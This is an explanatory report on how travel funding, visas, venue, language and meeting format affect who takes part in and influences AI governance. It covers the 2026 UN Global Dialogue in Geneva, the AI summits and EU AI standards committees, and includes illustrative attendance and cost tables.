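# How travel funding, venue and meeting format affect whose values enter AI governance

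## How can practical arrangements decide whose values count?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies that set how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners work out these rules in meetings and consultations, where they bring their own values, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit or how to weigh privacy against security. Attending a meeting in Geneva requires an air fare and often a visa, and responding to a consultation in English requires good English. A *participation filter* is any practical condition, such as cost, a visa, language or timing, that makes some people less likely to take part or be heard.

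Practical arrangements affect who takes part in a field where power is already unequal. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes authority over AI as concentrated in a few states and in large technology companies, most of them American or Chinese. Countries in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia mostly adopt systems and rules that others designed. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) says that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in the international discussion. It is an open question how much of this imbalance comes from air fares and visas.

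### From invitation to influence

A hypothetical digital-rights lawyer in a low-income country represents people whom an automated system has wrongly cut off from welfare payments. She has relevant experience to share at a meeting on AI rules in Geneva, but nine things must go right before it makes a difference there. The entry rules and deadlines she faces are real, and most come from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of July 2026.

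A civil-society expert who needs funding to attend a meeting has to hear of it before the funding deadline. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* offered to bring such experts from aid-receiving countries to the Dialogue, but applications closed on 18 May, seven weeks before the opening, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* (2026).

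She also has to be eligible. According to the United Nations registration page, everyone had to submit a copy of a passport or identity card, and non-governmental organisations also had to submit a signed nomination letter on official letterhead. Individuals without an organisation could not register, and the organisers reviewed every request. Our lawyer has a letterhead, but an informal group of data-labelling workers may not.

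Attendance also depends on money. The Heinrich Böll Foundation promised flights, airport transport and up to three nights' lodging to people who had applied both to the foundation and to the UN's own support scheme. Its list of covered costs does not include meals, the visa fee or lost earnings. Funds like this are small and tend to favour people already on the programme. For example, RightsCon (2025), a large conference on digital rights, expected to support about 70 participants at its 2026 edition and gave priority to speakers, facilitators and session organisers.

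A visa application usually needs a letter of invitation, which tends to come only after the funding decision. RightsCon planned to close applications on 5 January, announce its grants in late January and send visa letters in February. Seven weeks is a tight schedule for these steps, particularly if the nearest consulate is in another country and keeps the applicant's passport while it decides. She also needs leave from work, someone to take over her court hearings that week, and perhaps someone to look after her children.

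If the practical arrangements work out, a person can attend. *Attendance* here means being present at a meeting or registered in an exercise, in person or online. *Government participation in virtual negotiations* (Bayer, Crippa and colleagues, 2024) separates attendance from what people do once they are there, because attendance "can be on paper only". It studies the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, where some governments send delegates who seldom or never speak.

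*Engagement* means taking part once present, by speaking, submitting text, voting or answering questions. The lawyer must first follow a fast debate in what may be her third language. Poor English can make the debate harder for her to understand and make others take her less seriously. Bayer and colleagues cite research finding that the IPCC's scientific authors often saw peers from the Global South who spoke English less confidently as less accomplished and less authoritative.

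A delegate at the meeting still has to get the floor, and she can be in only one room at a time. *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (Klöck, Baatz and Wendler, 2025) cites a count of at least 17 meetings running at once during the 2014 UN climate summit, not counting closed or informal ones. The last session of the 2019 summit overran by more than 40 hours. A large delegation can work in shifts when a session runs that late. *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) notes that some delegates from poorer countries have to leave before the end to catch their flights.

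If she does speak, someone still has to write down what she says. The IPCC's approval sessions have no verbatim transcript, so Bayer and colleagues counted interventions from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a reporting service whose writers sit in on environmental talks. They warn that the bulletin concentrates on notable interventions and may miss some. A process's *elicited values* are the preferences and priorities it records from its participants, so they exclude any point that goes unrecorded, however well she made it.

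In the last step, someone acts on the lawyer's point. *Influence* is a change in the agenda, text, decision or AI system that would not have happened without the participant. It is hard to establish because we can't observe what would have happened without her. If she asked for a right of appeal against automated decisions and the final text contains one, she may have caused it, or three governments may have already planned to propose the same clause. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, count influence only where an organisation intentionally passes on information that alters how negotiators behave. Much research has used a looser standard, and Andresen and Gulbrandsen, in a chapter on green NGOs and climate compliance, complain that studies have often confused influence with access, activity or resources.

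Each of the nine losses can be modest. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 lawyers like her and 1,000 equally able lawyers who live near Geneva and work in English face the same steps. At each step, 80% of those remaining in the first group get through, compared with 95% in the second.

| Stage reached | Steps passed | Distant lawyers (80% per step) | Local lawyers (95% per step) | Ratio |
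|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the room | 5 | 328 | 774 | 2.4 |
| Has spoken | 7 | 210 | 698 | 3.3 |
| On the record | 8 | 168 | 663 | 4.0 |
| Changed something | 9 | 134 | 630 | 4.7 |

A difference of 15 percentage points at each step produces a nearly fivefold gap by the end, and an organiser who counts only attendees misses half of it. Real odds at the last step are far worse for everybody, which lowers both totals without closing the relative gap. One remedy can do little alone. If a travel fund eliminated every loss at the paying step, 168 distant lawyers would reach the end instead of 134, compared with 630 local ones.

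This shifts the *values* in the outcome only if the people who drop out would have said something different from those who stay.

### Where the rules get made

The lawyer could aim at four kinds of process, and they differ a good deal in what they produce.

Intergovernmental meetings bring together government delegations, often with companies and civil society as observers. A few of these meetings produce binding law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, and the European Union had ratified it a month earlier, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry. A treaty binds only the parties that ratify it, and countries that help draft one may not join. Okolo and Raji report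 that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the drafting, yet by July 2025 no country from the Global Majority (their term for the marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania) had signed. Other intergovernmental meetings produce only advice or political declarations. The UN Dialogue, for example, involves no negotiation and ends in a summary by its two co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

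Of the four, standards committees may matter most to a company's engineers. The European Union's AI Act states duties in general terms, such as human oversight of high-risk systems, and committees of experts turn them into technical specifications. Following such a standard is voluntary. But once the European Commission has accepted it and published the reference, authorities must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the law unless they can prove otherwise, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. So an unelected committee settles much of what "human oversight" means in practice. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which further limits who can take part. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that by mid-2026 the member states had approved the first of these standards, on quality management, in a formal vote. The EU's codes of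 practice for AI do a similar job for general-purpose models but carry no such presumption.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen partly by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Members don't need expertise or an institutional affiliation. A government can normally accept or reject their recommendations.

Public-input exercises are surveys, online discussions or panels, some of them run by AI companies, whose results are meant to guide an AI system or AI policy. They can reach far more people than a conference can, but they too are normally advisory. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies to AI the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, whose eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. It places most AI users on the "informing" or "consultation" rungs at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) uses the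 same ladder to argue that user surveys and one-off consultations are token gestures unless they create an enforceable right of influence. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) goes further and treats participation as documented influence that can be linked to a change in an AI system or its governance. Most consultations would fail that test, or at least could not show that they passed it.

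The processes that ordinary people can enter most easily tend to produce advice. Treaties and standards have legal effect, but people can help shape them only through governments and national committees. Opening advisory processes to more people gives those people little influence unless someone with authority has committed to using the results.

### Borrowing evidence from climate and food

AI governance is too young to have much of a record, and the UN Dialogue has met once. The UN climate negotiations have published lists of participants since 1995, and Klöck and Castro turned them into a database of 54 meetings up to 2019, covering 195 states and the European Union. The lists give names and affiliations, so Klöck and Castro could count how many earlier meetings each delegate had attended and what share of a delegation returned from one session to the next. Records this long show what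 happens when the venue or funding changes. For instance, earlier studies that Klöck and Castro review found that countries send fewer delegates the farther away the summit is. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for two UN agencies, also lists the participants in its sessions. It resembles an AI standards committee more closely than a climate summit does, since its work is technical and its texts affect what firms can sell.

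The comparison with climate talks is weakest on who holds power. Climate negotiators work by consensus, so even a very small state can in principle block a decision. No such veto exists over a company that trains a large AI model. Okolo and Raji argue that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards to which other nations have to adjust, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* doubts whether "we, the peoples" can govern AI at all. A lawyer who manages to speak in Geneva may therefore be addressing people who could not grant her request even if they wanted to. Influence is also harder to study at AI meetings, because researchers can trace changes in a climate text negotiated line by line but can trace much less in a co-chairs' summary. Evidence about who attends and speaks at climate talks probably applies reasonably well to AI meetings, but evidence about influence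 applies less well.

### The case for power, expertise and political will

Many scholars of international negotiation would say that visas and air fares matter little, because strong states get their way through their power, skilled negotiators do better than unskilled ones, and governments that care about an issue find the money to attend.

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, put a version of this to the test. He interviewed delegates from 58 countries in 2009 and 2010 about their positions on eight issues, among them emission targets and climate finance, and compared the answers with the agreement that governments reached in Cancún in December 2010. Each country received a score on each issue:

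success = 100 × (1 − distance between position and outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

On Weiler's scale, a country that got exactly what it wanted scores 100, and one as far from the outcome as possible scores 0. Countries with the largest total GDP could expect to score over 30 points more than those with the smallest, other things equal. Delegation size barely predicted success, and it was significant only when Weiler left GDP out of the model. This suggests that large delegations had looked effective because rich and powerful countries send them.

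This is serious but not conclusive evidence against the idea that more seats mean more influence. Weiler interviewed people at the negotiations, so his data exclude countries that could not get there at all. A single coefficient fitted across delegations of every size could also miss a threshold. Klöck and colleagues propose one, roughly estimating that a country needs at least about 15 delegates to follow a climate summit properly, though they do not claim that adding more guarantees success.

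Another problem is that the score measures closeness to the outcome, which is not strictly the same as influence. A country whose wishes happened to match the final text scores well even if its delegates did nothing to shape it. Weiler acknowledges the role of luck and replies that nobody is likely to be lucky on eight issues at once. That is a fair reply about luck, but less convincing for countries with moderate positions. He found that countries with extreme positions did badly, and he calls this probably his strongest finding. But he measured extremity as distance from the average position, and a compromise among nearly all the world's governments will usually land near the average, so part of that result may be built into the measure.

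Power alone did not determine the scores in Weiler's data. The United States had one of the lowest overall scores, while countries more vulnerable to climate change did better, with the most vulnerable scoring about 16 points higher than the least vulnerable. Weiler suggests that vulnerability gives countries moral authority. It is unknown whether exposure to harm from AI would earn a country the same hearing.

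There is also evidence, mostly from individual cases, that expertise and political will matter. Klöck and Castro attribute Saudi Arabia's outsized role in the climate talks partly to one skilful lead negotiator who stayed for years. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands invested heavily in sending the same team to every session. Klöck and Castro also cite a count in which Guinea had 398 delegates at the 2015 Paris summit and two at the next working session in Bonn, a difference that poverty alone cannot explain. The United States can easily afford to send delegates, but it was absent from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* cites an Axios report that US officials did not get permission to go.

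For AI, low participation counts are often consistent with either exclusion or disagreement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety, and treats this as a severe lack of participation. But a government may not have signed because nobody invited it, or because it read the text and disliked it.

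A rich state can buy plane tickets, specialists and leverage from the same budget, so comparing rich countries with poor ones can't fully separate the effects of logistics from those of power. Better evidence comes from cases where a meeting's arrangements changed while the balance of power stayed roughly the same, such as when a fund started paying fares or a session moved online.

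## Who has reached the table at the UN's AI dialogue and the AI summits?

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, compared the membership of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. They included the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration that governments signed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the initiatives, while seven states belonged to all of them. The body recommended an inclusive policy dialogue at the UN, and the General Assembly established one in August 2025.

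The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations. Six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers attended. The UN's advisory body on AI had found that only 75 member states belonged to any of the seven earlier AI governance initiatives. If all 163 delegations came from UN members, at least 88 represented countries that the body had found in none of those initiatives.

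This widened attendance a great deal, but attending for two days commits a government to nothing, whereas joining an initiative usually means endorsing a text. The 2024 count is also out of date, because rival groupings have formed since. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and that 34 countries joined the United States in a June 2026 statement on AI and economic growth. Some of the 118 may now belong to one or both of these groupings.

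### How many people came to Geneva

Attendance counts range from 2,200 to 12,000, partly because they cover different events. The UN's figure for the Dialogue is over 3,000, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, also gives 4,200 and cites the UN's FAQ, though the FAQ now gives the figure as over 3,000. The two co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries straight after the meeting, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The figure of 12,000 comes from ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with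 global push* (2026) and covers a whole week of technology events in the host city.

The 3,000 figure may be the number of people who attended, and the 4,200 figure the number who registered. If so, it would be useful to know who the other 1,200 were, because people whose visas arrive too late register but don't attend. The published totals aren't detailed enough to show this.

All 193 member states were invited, but about 30 sent nobody, so the claim that all 193 sat at the same table, which Tanner and colleagues repeat, is wrong. The attendance totals don't show whether the absent countries lacked money, staff or interest.

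### Paying for the trip

Campaigners had anticipated the funding problem. More than 40 organisations asked for financial and logistical support for under-represented groups and regions (CADE, *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue*). In March 2026, the African digital-rights organisation Paradigm Initiative warned that participation would stay limited unless civil society in the Global South had the resources to take part (CADE, *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue*).

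The UN relied on voluntary contributions. Its Digital Cooperation Fund and the Dialogue's secretariat issued a global call for applicants, and the secretariat chose recipients from developing countries. Donors then gave money or paid expenses directly. The General Assembly required the UN to publish all contributions. The UN lists four contributors, including only one government and no technology companies: the ASEAN Foundation, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

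The UN's account identifies who paid for the scheme but doesn't include the number of applicants or the number of people funded. Readers can't tell whether the scheme brought ten people to Geneva or 300, or what share of applicants it turned away. Both numbers would be easy to publish, and they would show how much demand went unmet.

Donors who pay for civil-society participants to attend also gain some say over which views are represented. The Heinrich Böll Foundation is close to the German Green party, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung to the Social Democrats. The Böll Foundation offered its fellows the chance to speak on issues central to "the global green movement", among them ecology, labour and conflict, and asked applicants for up to 300 words on the biggest challenge in AI governance. A foundation can reasonably support people who share its concerns, but if foundations with similar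 politics pay for most of the funded places, the funded group will probably care more about those concerns than civil society in the same countries does.

Applicants also had to seek money before they knew whether they would speak. On 8 June, three weeks after the foundation's deadline, the co-chairs announced by letter that the speaker lists were open (United Nations, 2026). An organisation with its own travel budget can accept that uncertainty more easily than one that needs a grant and has to justify it.

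### Who wrote and who spoke

Sending a written submission to the Dialogue cost much less than attending. The UN opened an online portal months in advance and received 1,532 submissions before it closed on 30 April. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Aneja and Gupta call the regional share striking. It is high compared with most international consultations on technology, but it may still be lower than the two continents' share of the world's population, which is roughly three-quarters.

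Speaking time was scarce in the plenaries. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two hours on the first morning for a high-level plenary of governments and one hour for a plenary of other stakeholders. If each speaker in the second session took three minutes, only 20 of the more than 1,000 organisations could speak. More people could speak in the four thematic discussions, where they signed up for speakers' lists in advance, and in 59 side events, which had about 100 additional speakers and moderators.

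The organisers spread the leading roles widely. They received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations for eight posts as co-leads of the thematic discussions. The co-chairs picked ministers from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica and Spain, a company founder, and the heads of three non-profit organisations, one of them the Kenyan lawyer Linda Bonyo. Civil society also had a keynote in a plenary on the second day, which Chima delivered for the Association for Progressive Communications (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*).

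A few prominent roles are not enough to show whether Asia and Africa had as large a share of the speeches as they had of the submissions. That would require counting speakers by region and sector, which should be feasible because the United Nations has put automatic transcripts online, though it warns that they are not official records.

In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A barrier that kept out civil society but not governments would therefore have changed the values expressed. The ITU compared types of organisation, not regions, so we can't tell whether an African campaign group would side with its own government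 or with a campaign group in Europe.

The effect of "including the Global South" depends on who attends. Aneja and Gupta, who work at an Indian research group, criticise the UN's assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself. They object that the Dialogue listed opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. Many developing-country governments would presumably disagree. Funding more officials to travel to Geneva may strengthen the call for access, while funding more campaigners may strengthen the call for limits.

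Governments also differed from one another. EJIL:Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. Uruguay, a member of the group, did refer to human rights law in its own statement, as did the EU and Australia. A member without the money or staff to prepare and deliver its own statement is heard only through the group, and its particular views can be lost. Wealth does not explain the whole pattern, since Japan's statement did not mention human rights either.

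Governments' priorities appear to have fared better in the outcome. According to the United Nations' summary, the co-chairs listed four areas of emerging agreement. Three of these are gaps in infrastructure, skills and institutions; the need to build capacity as well as access; and human rights and the protection of children. Safety, the first choice of most non-government groups, has no area of its own. This could mean that governments had more influence, or that people agreed less about safety and the co-chairs left it out because they were looking for points of agreement. To tell which, someone would have to compare the submissions, speeches and summary point by point.

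### Does a meeting without negotiation put countries on an equal footing?

The United Nations says it deliberately chose to end the Dialogue with a co-chairs' summary so that every country could take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. The practical case for this is good, because parallel and overnight negotiating sessions favour large delegations. At the Dialogue, no more than two thematic discussions ran at once, so a delegation of two could follow everything on the formal programme.

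However, when nobody negotiates, a small state also loses its power to block a consensus, which it could otherwise trade for concessions. A country at the Dialogue can only hope that the co-chairs include its view. The format probably makes engagement more equal while giving everyone less influence, and a powerful state that can act alone loses the least. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) similarly finds that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

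Equal footing among countries also does little for people outside government. Three weeks after the meeting, five coalitions of civil-society groups published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue an important start, but wrote that it had not sufficiently represented women and Indigenous Peoples, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly.

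Most of the coalitions' practical requests concern attending and being heard. They want the secretariat to help people from the Global South obtain visas. They also ask it to confirm speakers explicitly and announce any panel changes at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some people arrived unsure whether or how they would speak. They want some of the speaking roles given to developing countries to go to civil society, and they want another way to contribute for people who could not attend or did not get a chance to speak.

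The coalitions give no numbers for these complaints, so it is hard to judge how common each problem was. They also have an interest in more speaking time for groups like themselves. The list of co-leads allows a limited check of the complaint about women. Three of the eight co-leads were women, as was one of the two co-chairs, which is short of parity but not a severe shortage. Women may have been scarcer among ordinary speakers. The complaint about visas is easy to believe, and the secretariat could easily test it by asking people who registered but didn't arrive what had stopped them.

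The United States kept its distance from the Dialogue by choice, not because of logistics. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the country was absent when the process launched in 2025 and was alone in pushing back against it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States did take part in Geneva at working level, and a White House adviser spoke in favour of adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. Notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) also record the American speech. Aneja and Gupta go too far when they write of the "absence of the United States" there.

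A travel fund would not have raised the rank of the American delegation. Microsoft and Meta joined the 2025 launch even though the US government did not, so official reluctance did not keep American interests out of the process. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies also had a working lunch with technology executives at their 2026 summit in France, and had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others. Large AI companies can therefore reach heads of government without relying on a three-minute speaking slot in Geneva.

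### The summits, from 100 people to 600,000

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits that the UN does not run. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India followed. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put attendance at 100 people in Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris in 2025 and 600,000 in New Delhi in February 2026. They give no figure for Seoul in 2024. The New Delhi summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation.

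The attendance figures of 100 for Bletchley and 600,000 for New Delhi are not directly comparable. Bletchley was a small meeting, while New Delhi was a week of panels with a trade exhibition attached, and its total may include people who came mainly for the exhibition. It is also unclear whether someone who came on three days was counted once or three times. The growth shows that far more people could attend, but not how many had a chance to affect anything.

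Attending the summit did not guarantee a place on its programme. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, analysed the 793 public events on the agenda just before the summit opened. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%, which left roughly 200 for everyone else. Chief executives had a roundtable and national leaders had a plenary, but civil society had no plenary of similar standing. Gupta directs an Indian digital-rights organisation that has often opposed the government, and a session's organiser doesn't determine who speaks in it. Still, the figures show how the agenda was structured, and visitors could do little to change that once they had arrived.

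The New Delhi summit had open admission to its site but restricted entry to the sessions with the most powerful people. Alanoca and Okolo cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who said that civil-society organisations were shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when heads of major technology companies attended. Nelson was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

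Alanoca and Okolo argue that earlier summits did not serve civil society much better, and that sessions on solidarity and AI's effects on society have not been central at any summit since Bletchley. Open admission at least lets people meet each other, and side events now regularly host researchers and campaigners whom the main programme leaves out.

The summit also coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which Nelson said had excluded important participants. Such a clash can keep away even people who have money and a visa, and it most affects those from particular cultures, who may well hold different views about AI. It is also one of the easiest barriers to remove, since organisers only need to check for holidays before booking the venue. Attendance totals don't count the people who stayed away because of the dates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

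Gupta reports that Delhi hotels charged up to $6,000 a night for a room. Most visitors will have paid far less, but a fixed travel grant covers less when hotel prices surge.

One programme, MAP-AI, funded travel to the India AI Impact Summit for four dozen academic and civil-society experts from the Global Majority, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*. The Initiative runs MAP-AI jointly with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The funded experts would have been a tiny fraction of the summit's 600,000 visitors. But MAP-AI also ran two days of its own events, one with close to 300 people and another with over 400, including officials and company staff. If all the funded experts attended the smaller event, they made up about a sixth of it.

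The second event had official status only as a satellite of the summit, but its participants' work continued after that week. The Global Network Initiative reports that the MAP-AI community sent submissions to the UN Dialogue during and after the New Delhi summit, and that the Dialogue's co-chairs came to a MAP-AI meeting in Geneva immediately after their own meeting closed. This shows how a travel grant can lead to a conversation with the people writing the Dialogue's summary. The project's own reports don't show whether any of the summary's wording changed as a result.

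### The 2027 meetings

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo worry about visas and cost, as Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world. They want the organisers to support the participants who most need help, choose dates that suit people from different regions and involve civil society in designing the agenda. They also cite as a warning the 2025 AI for Good summit, also held in Geneva, where almost half the speakers came from technology companies.

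The second UN Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the meeting will be back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology, so a delegate can attend both on one air fare. People coming from abroad will have to satisfy American entry rules. The UN is accepting contributions for travel support on a rolling basis, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation designed its fellowship to connect the Geneva and New York sessions.

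More may be at stake in New York than in Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation expects the new co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas, which would make the Dialogue more like a negotiation and put small delegations at a greater disadvantage. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, so a third would need a further decision by governments, although the UN describes the Dialogue as a recurring annual event.

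## What does it cost to help write AI standards and codes of practice?

The main cost of helping to write an AI standard is usually someone's salary, because the work involves years of reading drafts, answering comments and joining calls. The committee that writes Europe's AI standards was set up in June 2021, and its first standard under the AI Act passed a formal vote only in mid-2026, whereas the UN Dialogue lasted two days.

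Some of the duties these committees have to spell out are loosely defined. Under the AI Act, the risk a high-risk system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no threshold. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes what a standard can require in practice, such as a hazard analysis, a test with stated metrics or a log with specified fields.

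A definition can also settle a question of values. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an unnamed committee member who objected that the definition of risk in the international AI standards would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) confirms that the international standard on AI management treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people.

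### Getting a seat

Two committees do most of this work. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) writes international AI standards for ISO and IEC. JTC 21, a committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards that support the AI Act, sometimes by adopting an SC 42 text. Both work through national delegations. The digital-rights lawyer from a low-income country could therefore seek a place only on SC 42, and only if her country's standards body takes part.

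A European non-profit would start by joining its national standards body, usually for a fee, and asking for a place on the "mirror committee", where, the European Commission explains, national stakeholders agree the position their country will take to the European or international committee. The national body can also nominate experts to the working groups that draft the text. But eight of the 14 EU member states that answered a survey in the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review* (2024) had no office or contact person for small firms, academics and civil-society groups that wanted to take part.

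Drafts and minutes are on a platform that requires a personal login. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents. Finished standards usually cost money because standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling them, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025).

Members also need precise English. In a draft, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Someone who misses the change from "shall" to "should" in a clause on human oversight won't notice that a requirement has become a recommendation.

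There are two alternatives to the national route. An international organisation can become a liaison of SC 42, and ISO lists 28 of these, including Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In Europe, anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during its public enquiry without joining anything. Commenting is free but takes time, and it happens late in the process. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so those who already have an internal policy to submit "can set the frame".

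### A year's budget for a small non-profit

JTC 21 held three plenaries in 2024, in Dublin, Bath and Turin. Its 2025 plenaries included four-day meetings in Stavanger and Copenhagen. SC 42 holds plenaries about every six months, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its 2023 plenary in Berlin lasted five days. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, attended one in Sydney.

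Most of the work happens between plenaries. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the group drafting the risk-management standard had to work through more than 400 requests for reconsideration. Three consultations on other AI texts were due to close between 22 January and 12 February 2026, with three more drafts due to go out for enquiry at about the same time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC calls following it all and consolidating the feedback "a full-time job".

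The budget below is for a non-profit in an EU country that sends one expert. All the prices are assumptions, including the membership fee, which each national body sets.

| Item | Assumption | JTC 21 only | JTC 21 and SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Half a post, or three-quarters for both, at €70,000 a year full-time | €35,000 | €52,500 |
| National membership | One fee covers both committees | €1,000 | €1,000 |
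| JTC 21 plenaries | Three trips within Europe at €1,300 | €3,900 | €3,900 |
| SC 42 plenaries | One European trip at €1,500, one overseas at €2,900 | – | €4,400 |
| Copies of standards | A few a year | €500 | €500 |
| **Total** | | **€40,400** | **€62,300** |

Staff time makes up 87% of the cost of taking part in JTC 21 alone, and would still make up nearly four-fifths if the fee were five times as high. A grant that covered every plenary trip would save the organisation about a tenth of its costs. Following the meetings online would save about the same where that is possible, as ETUC says it was in Stavanger. An organisation that joined at the start and spent this much each year would have spent about €200,000 before the first AI Act standard passed its vote.

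Travel takes up a larger share of the budget where wages are low. If the half-time expert cost €10,000 a year and had to fly to two distant SC 42 plenaries, travel would take about a third of the budget. A travel fund would therefore help a group in Nairobi more than one in Lisbon, though neither would benefit much unless someone had time to read the drafts.

The cost of taking part may well rise. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can't set thresholds that suit every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want additional standards for each field. This makes technical sense, but it would give a patients' group or a trade union more committees to follow.

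### What EU money has bought

EU law recognises four organisations that represent interests often missing from standards work: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. They can take part in JTC 21 but can't vote. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission put its average yearly grants at €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS.

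These sums cover all kinds of standards, including those for toys and machinery. At the prices above, one full-time AI expert would cost about a fifth of ETUC's grant.

The money has clearly helped these groups take part. The Commission evaluated the whole system in June 2025 and concluded that EU funding covers most of the four organisations' costs and that their technical work has increased. On AI, ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ETUC has also contributed to the drafts on risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work, though its grant is more than twice ETUC's, perhaps because environmental groups have more pressing standards to work on.

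SBS has the strongest position of the four. It convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which gives it real power because the convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. But SBS represents small businesses, and its interests won't always match those of the people businesses use AI on.

None of this strictly establishes influence. The Commission was evaluating a scheme it funds, and it mostly reports activity. Showing influence would require tracing a clause in a standard to a funded group's proposal, which is hard while drafts and minutes stay confidential. The four organisations also told the evaluators that slow procedures, the cost of participation and a shortage of skills still hold them back.

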